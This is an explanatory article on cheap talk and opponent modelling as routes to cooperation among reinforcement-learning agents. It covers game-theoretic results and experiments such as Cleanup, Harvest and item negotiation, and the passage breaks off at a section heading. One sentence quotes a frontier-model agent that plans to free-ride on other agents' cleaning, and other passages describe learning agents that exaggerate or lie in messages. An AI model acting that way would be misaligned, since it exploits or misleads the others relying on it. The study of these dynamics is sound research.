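# Cheap talk and models of other agents as routes to cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

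## Cheap talk, social dilemmas and learning agents

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is non-binding, unverifiable and has no direct effect on payoffs. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, have tested whether cheap talk helps agents cooperate when their interests partly conflict. Another method uses no messages and instead trains each agent to predict what the others will do next, so that it can take their likely responses into account. Both methods address the problem that agents who each do what is best for themselves can leave everyone worse off.

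### Costless messages

The three-part definition goes back at least to Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), which models firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Costless means sending the message does not itself change anyone's payoff. Nonbinding means the sender can still do anything afterwards. Nonverifiable means no third party, such as a court, can establish whether the message was true.

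Unlike cheap talk, a costly signal persuades because it is expensive. In the standard example from labour economics, an able worker pays for an education that a less able worker would not find worth buying, so an employer can infer ability from the purchase. A binding promise also differs from cheap talk, because it changes the signer's payoffs from later actions. Someone who breaks a contract, for example, pays damages.

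Free messages can still matter because listeners respond to them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company that must place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If she would prefer the demanding job whatever her ability, her claim to have high ability carries no information. Her messages are free in both cases, but only in the first do her interests match the company's. Even when interests overlap, communication may fail, because it is always possible to end up in what game theorists call babbling, where messages carry no information and listeners ignore them.

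### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A social dilemma is a situation where each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player case. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor makes the same offer to two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Silence here counts as cooperating and confession as defecting.

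With a commonly used set of payoffs, a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player therefore does better by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns at exploiting each other would also be worse than cooperating, since each player would average only 2.5 a round.

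In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either of them can leave to hunt hare alone. Each hunter does best by staying if the partner stays, but by hunting hare if the partner leaves. Cooperating is therefore the best response to a partner who cooperates, which is never true in the prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle to cooperation in the stag hunt is doubt about what the partner will do.

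In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) count both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt as social dilemmas. They separate two motives for defecting: greed, which is the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear, which is the prospect of cooperating alone. The prisoner's dilemma involves both motives, while the stag hunt involves only fear. A reassuring message could in principle remove fear but does nothing about greed, because a player of the prisoner's dilemma who fully believes that the partner will cooperate still earns more by defecting.

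### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, is a neural network in all the work discussed here. Training adjusts the network so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. The result of an action includes all later rewards, with distant ones discounted, so the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number slightly below 1. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which tests both messages and predictions of other agents in the same two games, sets γ at 0.99. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, so an agent gives less weight to future harm to itself than to an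 immediate gain of the same size.

The problem is harder than learning alone because each agent sees only part of the world (partial observation) and the others are learning at the same time. As Leibo and colleagues point out, an agent that treats the others as part of its environment then faces an environment that keeps changing. Behavior that worked early in training may stop working because the others have changed theirs.

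The reward also determines what kind of agent training produces. Self-interested agents learn from their own reward alone. Prosocial agents learn from a sum that includes the rewards of others. In the version Jaques and colleagues used, this is the agent's own reward plus η times everyone else's. A large enough η removes the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above and η at 1, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3 + 3 = 6 for cooperating and 5 + 0 = 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 + 5 = 5 for cooperating and 1 + 1 = 2 for defecting. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does, as it is for any η above two thirds.

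Prosocial training raised the group's total in the experiments of Jaques and colleagues, with the best results at an η of 0.85, but the rewards were very unequally distributed. In one of their two games, they found no solution in which the group total exceeded 20 points and every agent earned something. The method also requires agents to observe each other's rewards, which competitors may have good reason to hide. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, object more fundamentally that maximising a joint reward assumes away the question of how cooperation could arise among individuals. Self-interested agents are therefore the hard case, and would provide the strongest test of whether a message channel helps agents cooperate.

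Adding a cheap-talk channel takes a small change to the set-up. At each step, every agent picks a symbol from a fixed set as well as an action, and at the next step it receives the other agents' symbols as part of its input. Jaques and colleagues use a separate output of the network to choose the symbol. Their best-performing message agents had nine symbols to choose from in one game and seven in the other.

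Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, explain that symbols start out meaningless and can gain meaning only through play. The sender must learn to use a symbol consistently and the receiver must learn to act on it, but neither has a reason to start before the other does. Some researchers make this easier by letting agents send strings of continuous numbers, which allow the training signal to pass from the receiver's network back into the sender's. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that this effectively turns the agents into one large network. With discrete symbols, each agent learns only from its own reward, which is the relevant case when their interests conflict. The representative studies in the survey mostly involve agents that share a single reward, so their success is weak evidence about agents that don't share one.

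This kind of symbol channel fits the definition of cheap talk reasonably well. Sending a symbol does not reduce the sender's reward, the sender can take any action afterwards, and a receiver with a limited view often cannot check the message. But the agents interact repeatedly, and Jaques and colleagues note that in this setting a sender gains nothing from unreliable messages, because it would gradually lose its influence over the listener. They add that this may not hold for agents that meet only once.

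### Cleanup and Harvest

The prisoner's dilemma treats cooperation as a single choice. Leibo and colleagues objected that real-life cooperation extends over time and is a property of a policy, not of one act. A step towards a river, for example, is part of cooperating only if the agent goes on to work there. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, which keeps the conflict of interests but spreads it over many steps in a simulated world, where agents must also learn the skills that cooperating requires.

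Cleanup and Harvest are two such games, and Hughes and colleagues give their rules in detail. Five agents move about a grid and collect apples, each worth +1. Each agent sees a 15 by 15 window of cells around itself. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which uses much the same rules, has maps of 20 by 25 cells for Cleanup and 24 by 26 for Harvest, so an agent sees less than half of the map at a time. Agents can also fire a fining beam. A hit takes 50 from the target and 1 from the shooter, and under Hughes and colleagues' rules a miss has no penalty.

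In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and at that limit they stop growing. Every episode begins with the river just past the limit, so nobody earns any reward until somebody cleans. Cleaning brings no reward, and an agent at the river cannot pick apples. An agent therefore earns more by staying in the orchard while others clean, but if all five stay there, they all get nothing. Economists call this a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives up reward to provide something that everyone shares. Not everyone has to clean at once, so the agents have to settle who cleans as well as whether anyone does. In the successful groups that Hughes and colleagues trained, two of the five agents consistently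 cleaned large amounts of waste.

In Harvest, which has no river, the chance that an apple grows back at a given step depends on how many apples remain within two cells: 5 per cent with three or more, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one, and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 20 steps in a well-stocked patch and 200 steps beside a single remaining apple, and a patch that the agents have stripped stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. An agent that leaves the last apples standing gives up a sure reward, and a neighbour may take them anyway. This is a commons dilemma, in which private gain depletes a shared resource. Agents cooperate in Harvest by holding back, rather than by doing unrewarded work as in Cleanup.

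Hughes and colleagues tested whether these rules produce dilemmas. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by preventing them from gathering in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they forced some to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to cooperate. They then compared what one more cooperator and one more defector would earn, given the number of other cooperators. This confirmed that individuals are tempted to defect even though everyone gains from cooperation. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

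The usual measure of cooperation in these games is collective reward, the sum of all agents' rewards from the environment. It needs some care because it includes fines, and one hit with the beam lowers the total by 51 points, the value of 51 apples. When Hughes and colleagues made agents dislike earning less than others, the agents policed Harvest with fines and kept the apples growing, but the group lost much of its reward to the fines.

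Versions of the games also differ, so scores from different studies are comparable only where the rules match. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), cleaning reduces the agent's reward by 1, and the penalty beam removes its target for 25 steps in addition to the fine. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses a version of Harvest in which the beam imposes a time-out but no fine. It cites an earlier finding that agents in this kind of Harvest sustain the apples by shooting competitors out of the game, not by voluntary restraint, so a high collective reward there would be poor evidence of cooperation.

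*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in open-ended versions of both games, and none fully resolved either dilemma. One agent described the temptation to free-ride in Cleanup: "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

### What a message could supply

A message in these games could carry information about the world. An agent at the river can see how much waste is left, an agent in the orchard can see whether apples have appeared, and each may lack what the other sees. An agent that reports that the river is filling with waste may get help, but one that reports a rich patch in Harvest attracts competitors, so it has some reason to keep quiet.

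A message could also announce what the sender intends to do. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues who want to dine together and need to pick a restaurant. If one says where she will go, her statement is credible for two reasons. She would want him to believe it only if it were true, which Farrell and Rabin call self-signalling. Once he believes it, she also wants to go there, which they call self-committing. An agent in Cleanup that is about to clean anyway is in a similar position if it says so, since the announcement can spare another agent a wasted trip.

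A promise is more demanding, because the sender commits to doing something that will not be in its interest when the time comes, such as leaving the last apples in a patch alone. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two partners in a joint venture with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. One says that she will work hard and expects him to do the same. She would like him to believe this whether or not it is true, and his belief gives her no reason to keep her word. Such a promise needs support beyond cheap talk, perhaps the threat of a fine or of losing a listener who has learned to distrust the sender.

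Agents can get some of the same information without messages by using a model of other agents (MOA), a part of an agent's network trained to predict what the others will do next from what the agent can see of them. An MOA mainly substitutes for messages about intentions, and it does not depend on the other agent's willingness to reveal them. It cannot directly detect apples outside the agent's view, although another agent's movements may reveal them. Like cheap talk, it does not bind any agent to an action. If agents learn to use their symbols, which self-interested agents may never do, one might expect messages to help more where agents see different things, and prediction to help more where behaviour is regular and in plain view. This leaves open when talking works better than predicting the other agent, when it works equally well, and when it works worse.

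## What game theory predicts about costless messages

Game theorists usually study talk by looking for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which no player would gain by changing her own behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. A message can carry information in equilibrium only if the sender has no reason to send a different one and the listener has a reason to act on it. Whether both conditions hold depends on how far the players' interests agree and on whether the message concerns a fact or a plan.

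### How much a biased sender can reveal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of talk about facts. In its best-known version, a sender observes a state θ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and sends a message to a receiver who cannot see θ. The receiver then picks an action y. The receiver wants the action to match the state and loses (y − θ)², while the sender wants a somewhat higher action and loses (y − θ − b)². Both players know b, the sender's bias, which measures how far their interests diverge.

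Full honesty is not an equilibrium here. If the receiver took reports at face value, the sender would report θ + b and get the action she wants. If the receiver corrected for this by subtracting b, she would add another b. Farrell and Rabin note that this argument seems to rule out credible talk altogether, but it assumes that messages have precise meanings. If the receiver recognises only a few broad messages, any exaggeration available to the sender may be too large to benefit her.

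Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of a limited number of intervals contains the state. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) identified incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

Wolitzky (2024), in his MIT lecture *Cheap Talk*, derives the intervals from two conditions. A receiver who learns only that the state lies between two cut-offs does best by choosing the midpoint. A sender whose state falls exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the messages for the intervals on either side, since otherwise senders just beside the cut-off would switch messages. Her ideal action, the cut-off plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. For three successive cut-offs θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, this means

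θ₂ + b = ½ [(θ₁ + θ₂)/2 + (θ₂ + θ₃)/2],

which simplifies to θ₃ − θ₂ = (θ₂ − θ₁) + 4b. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The higher interval has to be longer so that its midpoint is far enough away to put off a sender who is tempted to exaggerate.

Suppose there are N intervals and the lowest has length x. The lengths x, x + 4b, x + 8b and so on must add up to 1, so Nx + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since x must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

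With a bias of 0.05, the expression comes to 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the most that any equilibrium allows. The lowest interval has length 0.4/3, or about 0.133, and the cuts fall at 0.133 and 0.467. A sender who sees a state of 0.1 would ideally like an action of 0.15. The honest message gets her 0.067 and the next message up gets her 0.3, which is further from what she wants, so she tells the truth. Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist:

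| Intervals (b = 0.05) | Cuts | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.016 |

Three vague messages thus remove about four fifths of the receiver's loss. The sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus b², so, as Wolitzky points out, both players prefer the more informative equilibria. If the sender could commit to full honesty, her expected loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025. Because the receiver anticipates exaggeration, the sender loses more from being tempted to exaggerate than she could ever gain by exaggerating.

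As the bias grows, the messages become coarser. A bias of 0.1 allows two intervals. At 0.25, the second interval would have to be longer than the first by 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is the length of the whole range, so only babbling is possible at this bias or above.

This calculation does not include the number of available symbols. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) concludes that when agents' rewards partly conflict, no equilibrium can use the full capacity of a wide channel, however their networks are designed. On this view, richer messages require bringing the rewards closer together, making messages costly or giving one agent the power to commit itself.

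The exact limit depends on the details of the model, however. An important one is that the state can take any value, which lets the sender shade the truth slightly. Wolitzky instead considers four states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. Claiming the next state up then benefits the sender only if the bias is more than half the gap between states, so full honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.125. In the continuous model, a bias of 0.12 would allow at most two intervals. Many facts in a grid world are also discrete, such as whether a patch has any apples left.

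Cheap talk can also be informative when the sender has more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one of them. Praise for either good alone would be uninformative, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If the buyer hears only that comparison, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. Wolitzky doubts how robust such equilibria are, because the seller must be exactly indifferent between the two messages and a slight preference for selling one of the goods could eliminate them. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy Talk*, found that a small amount of random error in transmission can also raise welfare at almost every level of bias.

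### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

Babbling is an equilibrium even when the bias is zero, meaning both players want the same thing. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender loses nothing by choosing messages at random, and the receiver then gains nothing by reading them. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, the world is in state A or B with equal probability, and both players earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. They average 0.5 if they babble and 1 if the sender uses a different symbol for each state, and both are equilibria. Swapping the two symbols gives a third equilibrium with the same payoff as the second, so two pairs of agents trained separately can easily end up with incompatible codes.

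Every equilibrium of a game without a communication channel is still an equilibrium when one is added, because the players can ignore the channel. Agents that finish training without using the channel may therefore have learned correctly, and giving them more symbols would not solve the problem.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but think babbling is an absurd prediction for people who share a language. A job applicant could in principle say "swordfish" to mean that her ability is high and "sauerkraut" to mean that it is low, but people with a common language don't need to invent such a code. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Communication can therefore fail because the listener doesn't believe the message, but not because the listener doesn't understand it.

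Wolitzky reports a similar formal result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the sender reports the state literally and a tiny chance that the receiver takes the report literally. Suppose also that higher states never produce lower messages and higher messages never produce lower actions. Then only the equilibrium with the most intervals remains in the model above. This argument also requires messages to have a literal meaning. Arbitrary symbols have none, so neither argument explains how agents that begin with such symbols could avoid babbling.

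A shared language does not guarantee that players will reveal everything their incentives allow. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, an applicant knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she keeps this to herself, the employer hires her as a manager, which she prefers. In one equilibrium she reveals the task before she is hired, but this requires the employer to interpret every message, even a refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible for English speakers. It is less implausible for two agents whose vocabulary has only two symbols, neither of which can mean a refusal to answer.

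### Promises and plans

A sender who says what she will do can still do something else. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no promise changes anyone's best reply. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), a listener who believes the partner will cooperate with probability p expects to earn 3p by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, so a convincing promise, which raises p, increases the listener's gain from defecting.

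Talk can help much more when players hold back because they don't know whether the others are willing. Dean (2017), in his Columbia lecture *Cheap Talk*, describes a village where a hunt succeeds only if everyone joins. Success is worth 1 to each villager, and each has a private cost of hunting that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to slightly more than 1. Without talk, the only equilibrium is that nobody hunts. A villager will hunt only if her cost is below the chance that all the others join, so villagers with high costs stay home. This lowers the chance that everyone joins, which keeps more villagers home, until the chance falls to zero.

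If the villagers can announce "yes" or "no" beforehand, there is an equilibrium in which each says "yes" if her cost is at most 1, and hunts only if everyone has said "yes". With five villagers and costs of up to 1.1, the hunt then takes place about 62 per cent of the time. No villager gains by lying, because the hunt fails without her. In Cleanup, not everyone has to clean, so an agent could promise to clean, stay in the orchard and still eat the apples.

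The stag hunt lies between these cases, and theorists disagree about it. Farrell and Rabin discuss a version in which two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8, because he has no competition for the rabbits. A player should hunt stag only if she is at least seven eighths sure that her partner will, so a message would need to give her a lot of reassurance.

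Robert Aumann, in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), objected that the message would reassure nobody. A player wants her partner to hunt stag even if she means to hunt rabbits herself, because she then gets 8 instead of the 7 she would get if they both hunted rabbits. She would therefore say "I will hunt stag" whatever she planned to do, and her partner learns nothing from it. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the message is self-committing (if her partner believes it, she has a reason to keep her word) but not self-signalling.

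Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. Their view is easier to defend if the hunters decide what to hunt after talking. A player who expects her partner to believe her gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so she has no reason to break it. Aumann's argument is strongest when a player has already decided to hunt rabbits. It also depends on the payoffs, because such a player would gain nothing by lying if a lone rabbit hunter got 7 instead of 8. Whether talk helps is an empirical question, and *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested it with people.

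Honest talk can fail for another reason when players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If they go to different places, each gets 0. If they go together, the one whose favourite they attend gets 2 and the other gets 1. An announcement from either person alone would be credible, but if both speak at once and name different places, the announcements don't help them coordinate. In experiments with a similar game, one-way communication coordinated people much better than two-way communication. Deciding who cleans in Cleanup is a problem of this kind, and all the agents in that game send their symbols at once.

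### Repetition and reputation

Repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output. They can enforce the deal with a trigger strategy, in which each firm keeps output low until the other cheats, then permanently returns to competing.

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma above play indefinitely and discount the future at γ = 0.99, as Jaques and colleagues do. Two trigger players each earn 3 a round, for a discounted total of 300. A player who always defects against a trigger player earns 5 once and 1 a round after that, for a total of 104. If both always defect, each gets 100, and a trigger player who meets a constant defector gets 99. Keeping the deal is now a best reply to a partner who keeps it, and this holds for any γ of at least 0.5.

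With these totals, the choice between the two strategies becomes a stag hunt. Cooperation and constant defection are both equilibria, and the players may need to talk to move from defection to cooperation. Farrell and Rabin observe that Aumann's objection applies again, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to accept the deal, so that it can profit for one period. But trusting such a proposal is much less risky here than in the stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0. A player who tries the trigger strategy on a constant defector loses only one point (99 instead of 100), so the strategy is worth trying even if the player sees about a half per cent chance that the partner is sincere.

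Repetition can also support honesty about facts, through reputation. Suppose a lie brings the sender a one-off gain of g, and a listener who catches it ignores her from then on. If being believed is worth v to her at every later step, honesty is better for her as long as g is less than γv/(1 − γ), which is 99v when γ is 0.99. This supports what Jaques and colleagues suggest, that their agents would lose influence by sending unreliable messages. But if the listener catches only one lie in ten, the threshold drops to about 10v, and an agent in the orchard that hears a report about the river often cannot check it without leaving the apples. Reputation also does not start communication, since babbling remains an equilibrium however often the players meet.

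### Talk in evolving populations

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that players reason about each other. It models a population of players with fixed strategies, in which the more successful strategies spread. Occasionally a mutant with a new strategy appears, and the aim is to predict whether that strategy will take over or die out.

*Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (Robson, 1990) uses such a model to show how a costless signal can help a mutant invade a population stuck in a bad equilibrium. The mutant sends a signal that nobody else sends, cooperates with anyone who sends it back, and treats everyone else as the existing population does. This strategy became known as the secret handshake. In a population of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, a mutant gets a payoff of 1 against a defector, the same as defectors get against each other, but 3 against another mutant, so mutants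 spread.

But another mutant can send the signal and then defect. It gets 5 from each player that trusts the signal, while an honest signaller gets 3, so the liars take over and the population returns to defection. Robson concluded that cooperation in the one-shot game can arise only temporarily. *Communication and Common Interest* (2013) describes how communication can then break down, because players have no reason to listen when lying is common, and so no reason to talk.

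In a stag hunt, by contrast, the handshake can last, because a liar gets 8 from a trusting partner while an honest player gets 9. Robson thought the handshake would also make cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a later paper, *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001) allowed the signal to be costly and concluded more cautiously that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time as mutations become very rare.

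These models let any player meet any other. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) found that talk alone could not sustain cooperation in such populations when players were anonymous and met once, but that it did promote cooperation when players interacted only with their neighbours on a network. That model included only four strategies. Its successor, *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), included all eight combinations of signalling and responding, which changed the explanation of how cooperation arises.

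Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, used the same eight strategies to study the effect of players sometimes exploring at random. They simulated 2,500 players, who first either sent a cooperative signal or stayed silent and then chose whether to give up some payoff to give their partner a larger benefit. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals and what to do if the partner is silent. All the strategies carry a small "reasoning cost" except signalling and always cooperating, and staying silent and always defecting. At each update, a player usually compares itself with a random neighbour and tends to copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour is doing better. With a small probability, the player instead explores by switching to a random strategy.

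Without exploration, most runs ended in full cooperation or full defection. On networks where each player had about four neighbours, average cooperation peaked when roughly one update in a thousand was exploratory. Song and colleagues traced this to a cycle:

- Silent defectors give way to conditional cooperators, who signal and cooperate only with others who signal. This is the secret handshake.
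- Unconditional cooperators then replace many of the conditional ones, because they avoid the reasoning cost.
- With fewer players checking for the signal, a silent type that defects on signallers but cooperates with other silent players can exploit the unconditional cooperators.
- Constant defectors, who are also silent, exploit that type in turn, and the cycle starts again.

So the handshake breaks down here mainly because players stop checking for the signal, whereas in Robson's populations it broke down because players faked the signal. Exploration shortens the periods of defection between waves of cooperation, but too much of it breaks up the clusters in which conditional cooperators shield the others from defectors.

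The benefit disappeared when the temptation to defect or the reasoning cost was high. On networks with a few very well-connected players, cooperation was nearly complete without exploration and fell as exploration increased. When everyone could interact with everyone, cooperation failed without exploration and rose only trivially with it. The five agents in Cleanup share one river and one orchard, so in this respect they are closer to the population where everyone could interact and talk failed. But they also meet repeatedly, and the simulated players could not exploit repeated meetings because none of their strategies depended on past behaviour.

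### Whether learners reach these equilibria

Equilibrium analysis identifies behaviour that would persist once players had adopted it, but does not establish that agents learning by trial and error will ever adopt it. The same caution applies to evolutionary stability. *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2010) describes it as another test of whether an equilibrium survives particular disturbances, with limits to what it can reveal about the process of evolution. Garrido-Merchán draws a stronger conclusion from equilibrium analysis, that an informative code that is not an equilibrium will not survive training, but there is now evidence against this.

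In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model with a Q-learner, a simple algorithm that estimates the payoff from each message in each state and favours the messages with the highest estimates. They proved that babbling is unstable when the sender has no bias. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in some state, the receiver's action after that message moves slightly towards that state. The message then gives the sender a higher payoff in that state, so the sender uses it more. In simulations with 21 possible states, runs that started from babbling achieved at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication.

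None of the runs ended in full honesty, even when they started with it. Because the sender sometimes experiments, the receiver trusts each message a little less and chooses an action closer to the average. The sender then learns to exaggerate to compensate, and messages about the most extreme states become identical.

With a biased sender, none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria was stable, so learning never converged. In the simulations, the sender typically used a single message for all states above some threshold. Below the threshold, she revealed the state almost exactly, but the code kept changing as each state took over the message previously used for the state above it. Both players did better than in the best equilibrium. A learning sender can therefore convey more information than the equilibrium limit on the number of intervals would allow.

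This result assumes that the receiver always knows the sender's current code and responds to it perfectly. Calvano and colleagues show that it also holds for receivers that learn faster than the sender. They cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both players learned and still exchanged substantial information, but they have no comparable proof for that case. The learning rule also matters. *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) studies players who repeatedly switch to the best reply to each other's strategies. Under some conditions on the bias, these players return to the most informative equilibrium after a small disturbance, whereas the Q-learner moves away from it.

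Babbling can also be harder to escape when one state is much more common than the others. Skyrms (2010), in *Signals*, explains that evolution avoids uninformative equilibria in simple signalling games when the states are equally likely, but may not when they aren't. If one state occurs 99 per cent of the time, a receiver who ignores every message and always acts as if that state holds is already right 99 per cent of the time. A working code could improve on this by only one percentage point, so two learners would gain little by discovering it. Agents that seldom have anything useful to report may face the same problem, which could help explain why some trained agents never use their channels.

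## Experiments with a message channel and no reward for using it

Agents can leave a message channel unused because their interests conflict too much for informative messages to benefit them, or because training never finds a working code even though messages would help. Garrido-Merchán observes that game theorists ask whether informative talk is self-enforcing, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether a useful code will emerge. Adding a channel without changing anything else tests both at once. Experimenters can separate them by giving all agents the same reward, which removes the conflict, or by making the code trivial to learn, which removes most of the learning difficulty.

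### Dividing items with hidden values

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) report the best-known negative result in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. They trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent has its own hidden value, from 0 to 10, for one unit of each item. The agents take turns, starting with agent A, and can either propose which items to keep or accept the other's latest proposal, which ends the game. Both get nothing if they run out of turns or accept a proposal that asks for more items than the pool contains. In the main experiment, the turn limit varied at random between 4 and 10. If the limit were known, agent A could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that B would have to accept.

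The agents had up to two channels. Through the proposal channel, each agent saw the other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. The symbol channel carried strings of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. The symbols had no fixed meaning and committed the sender to nothing, so this was cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, the agents still made proposals but could not see the divisions they were accepting.

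Cao and colleagues repeated the training 20 times in each condition. They measured the pair's joint reward as a share of the best possible, which requires giving every item to the agent that values it more:

| Agents | Turn limit | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | random | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Self-interested | always 10 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
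| Prosocial | random | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Prosocial | always 10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

In the main experiment, exchanging symbols did not help self-interested agents. Their score of 0.75 is about what a pair gets when one agent takes every item, because a unit is worth 5 on average to a given agent and 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. This is roughly what happened, though which agent took everything varied. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recover the agents' hidden values from the messages. It was right 21 per cent of the time for agent A and 25 per cent for agent B, when chance would give 20 per cent.

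Binding proposals did help self-interested agents. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, agent A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 apiece, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. After four proposals, B kept four peppers and one cherry and A got the rest. The deal was worth 37 to A and 35 to B, or 72 out of a possible 77. But this success depended on the agents not knowing when the game would end. With a known limit of ten turns, pairs that could see proposals scored only 0.76 and used nearly every turn, as one would expect if A was waiting to make a final offer.

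Under the fixed limit, self-interested agents scored 0.74 with symbols and 0.23 with no channel. The symbols may have helped the agents reach a deal at all, but 0.74 is again about what a pair gets when one agent takes everything, so the score doesn't show that they learned what each other wanted.

Prosocial agents, who each received the sum of both rewards, did learn to communicate. Exchanging symbols raised their score only from 0.95 to 0.99, but that was about four fifths of the possible improvement. They had little room to improve because an agent can secure more than 90 per cent of the best joint reward without knowing anything about its partner, by keeping whatever it values above 5 and giving away the rest. Villanger and Bojesen (2023), in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, estimated by simulation that the best possible score without messages is about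 0.92 in a similar cooperative game with divisible items. The classifier recovered B's values 81 per cent of the time but A's only 26 per cent, so B had become the speaker and A the listener.

The same networks learned a code when they shared a reward, so neither the networks nor the vocabulary can explain why self-interested agents failed to learn one. Conflicting interests are the most obvious explanation, but a shared reward also makes learning easier by giving the speaker a clearer signal when a message has helped. Crawford and Sobel's model rules out communication only when interests diverge by a large amount. Cao and colleagues read it as ruling out communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, and took their result as support for it. They also conjectured that one-shot play contributed to the failure, because agents with no memory of earlier games cannot punish a partner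 whose proposals contradict its messages.

Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten, some self-interested and some prosocial. When half the community was prosocial, a prosocial agent A developed a code only if its partners were anonymous. With prosocial partners, it scored 0.98 when they were anonymous and it used the code, and 0.97 when it could tell its partners apart and had no code. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents who could recognise prosocial partners had no need to read their messages.

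### How much conflict talk can survive

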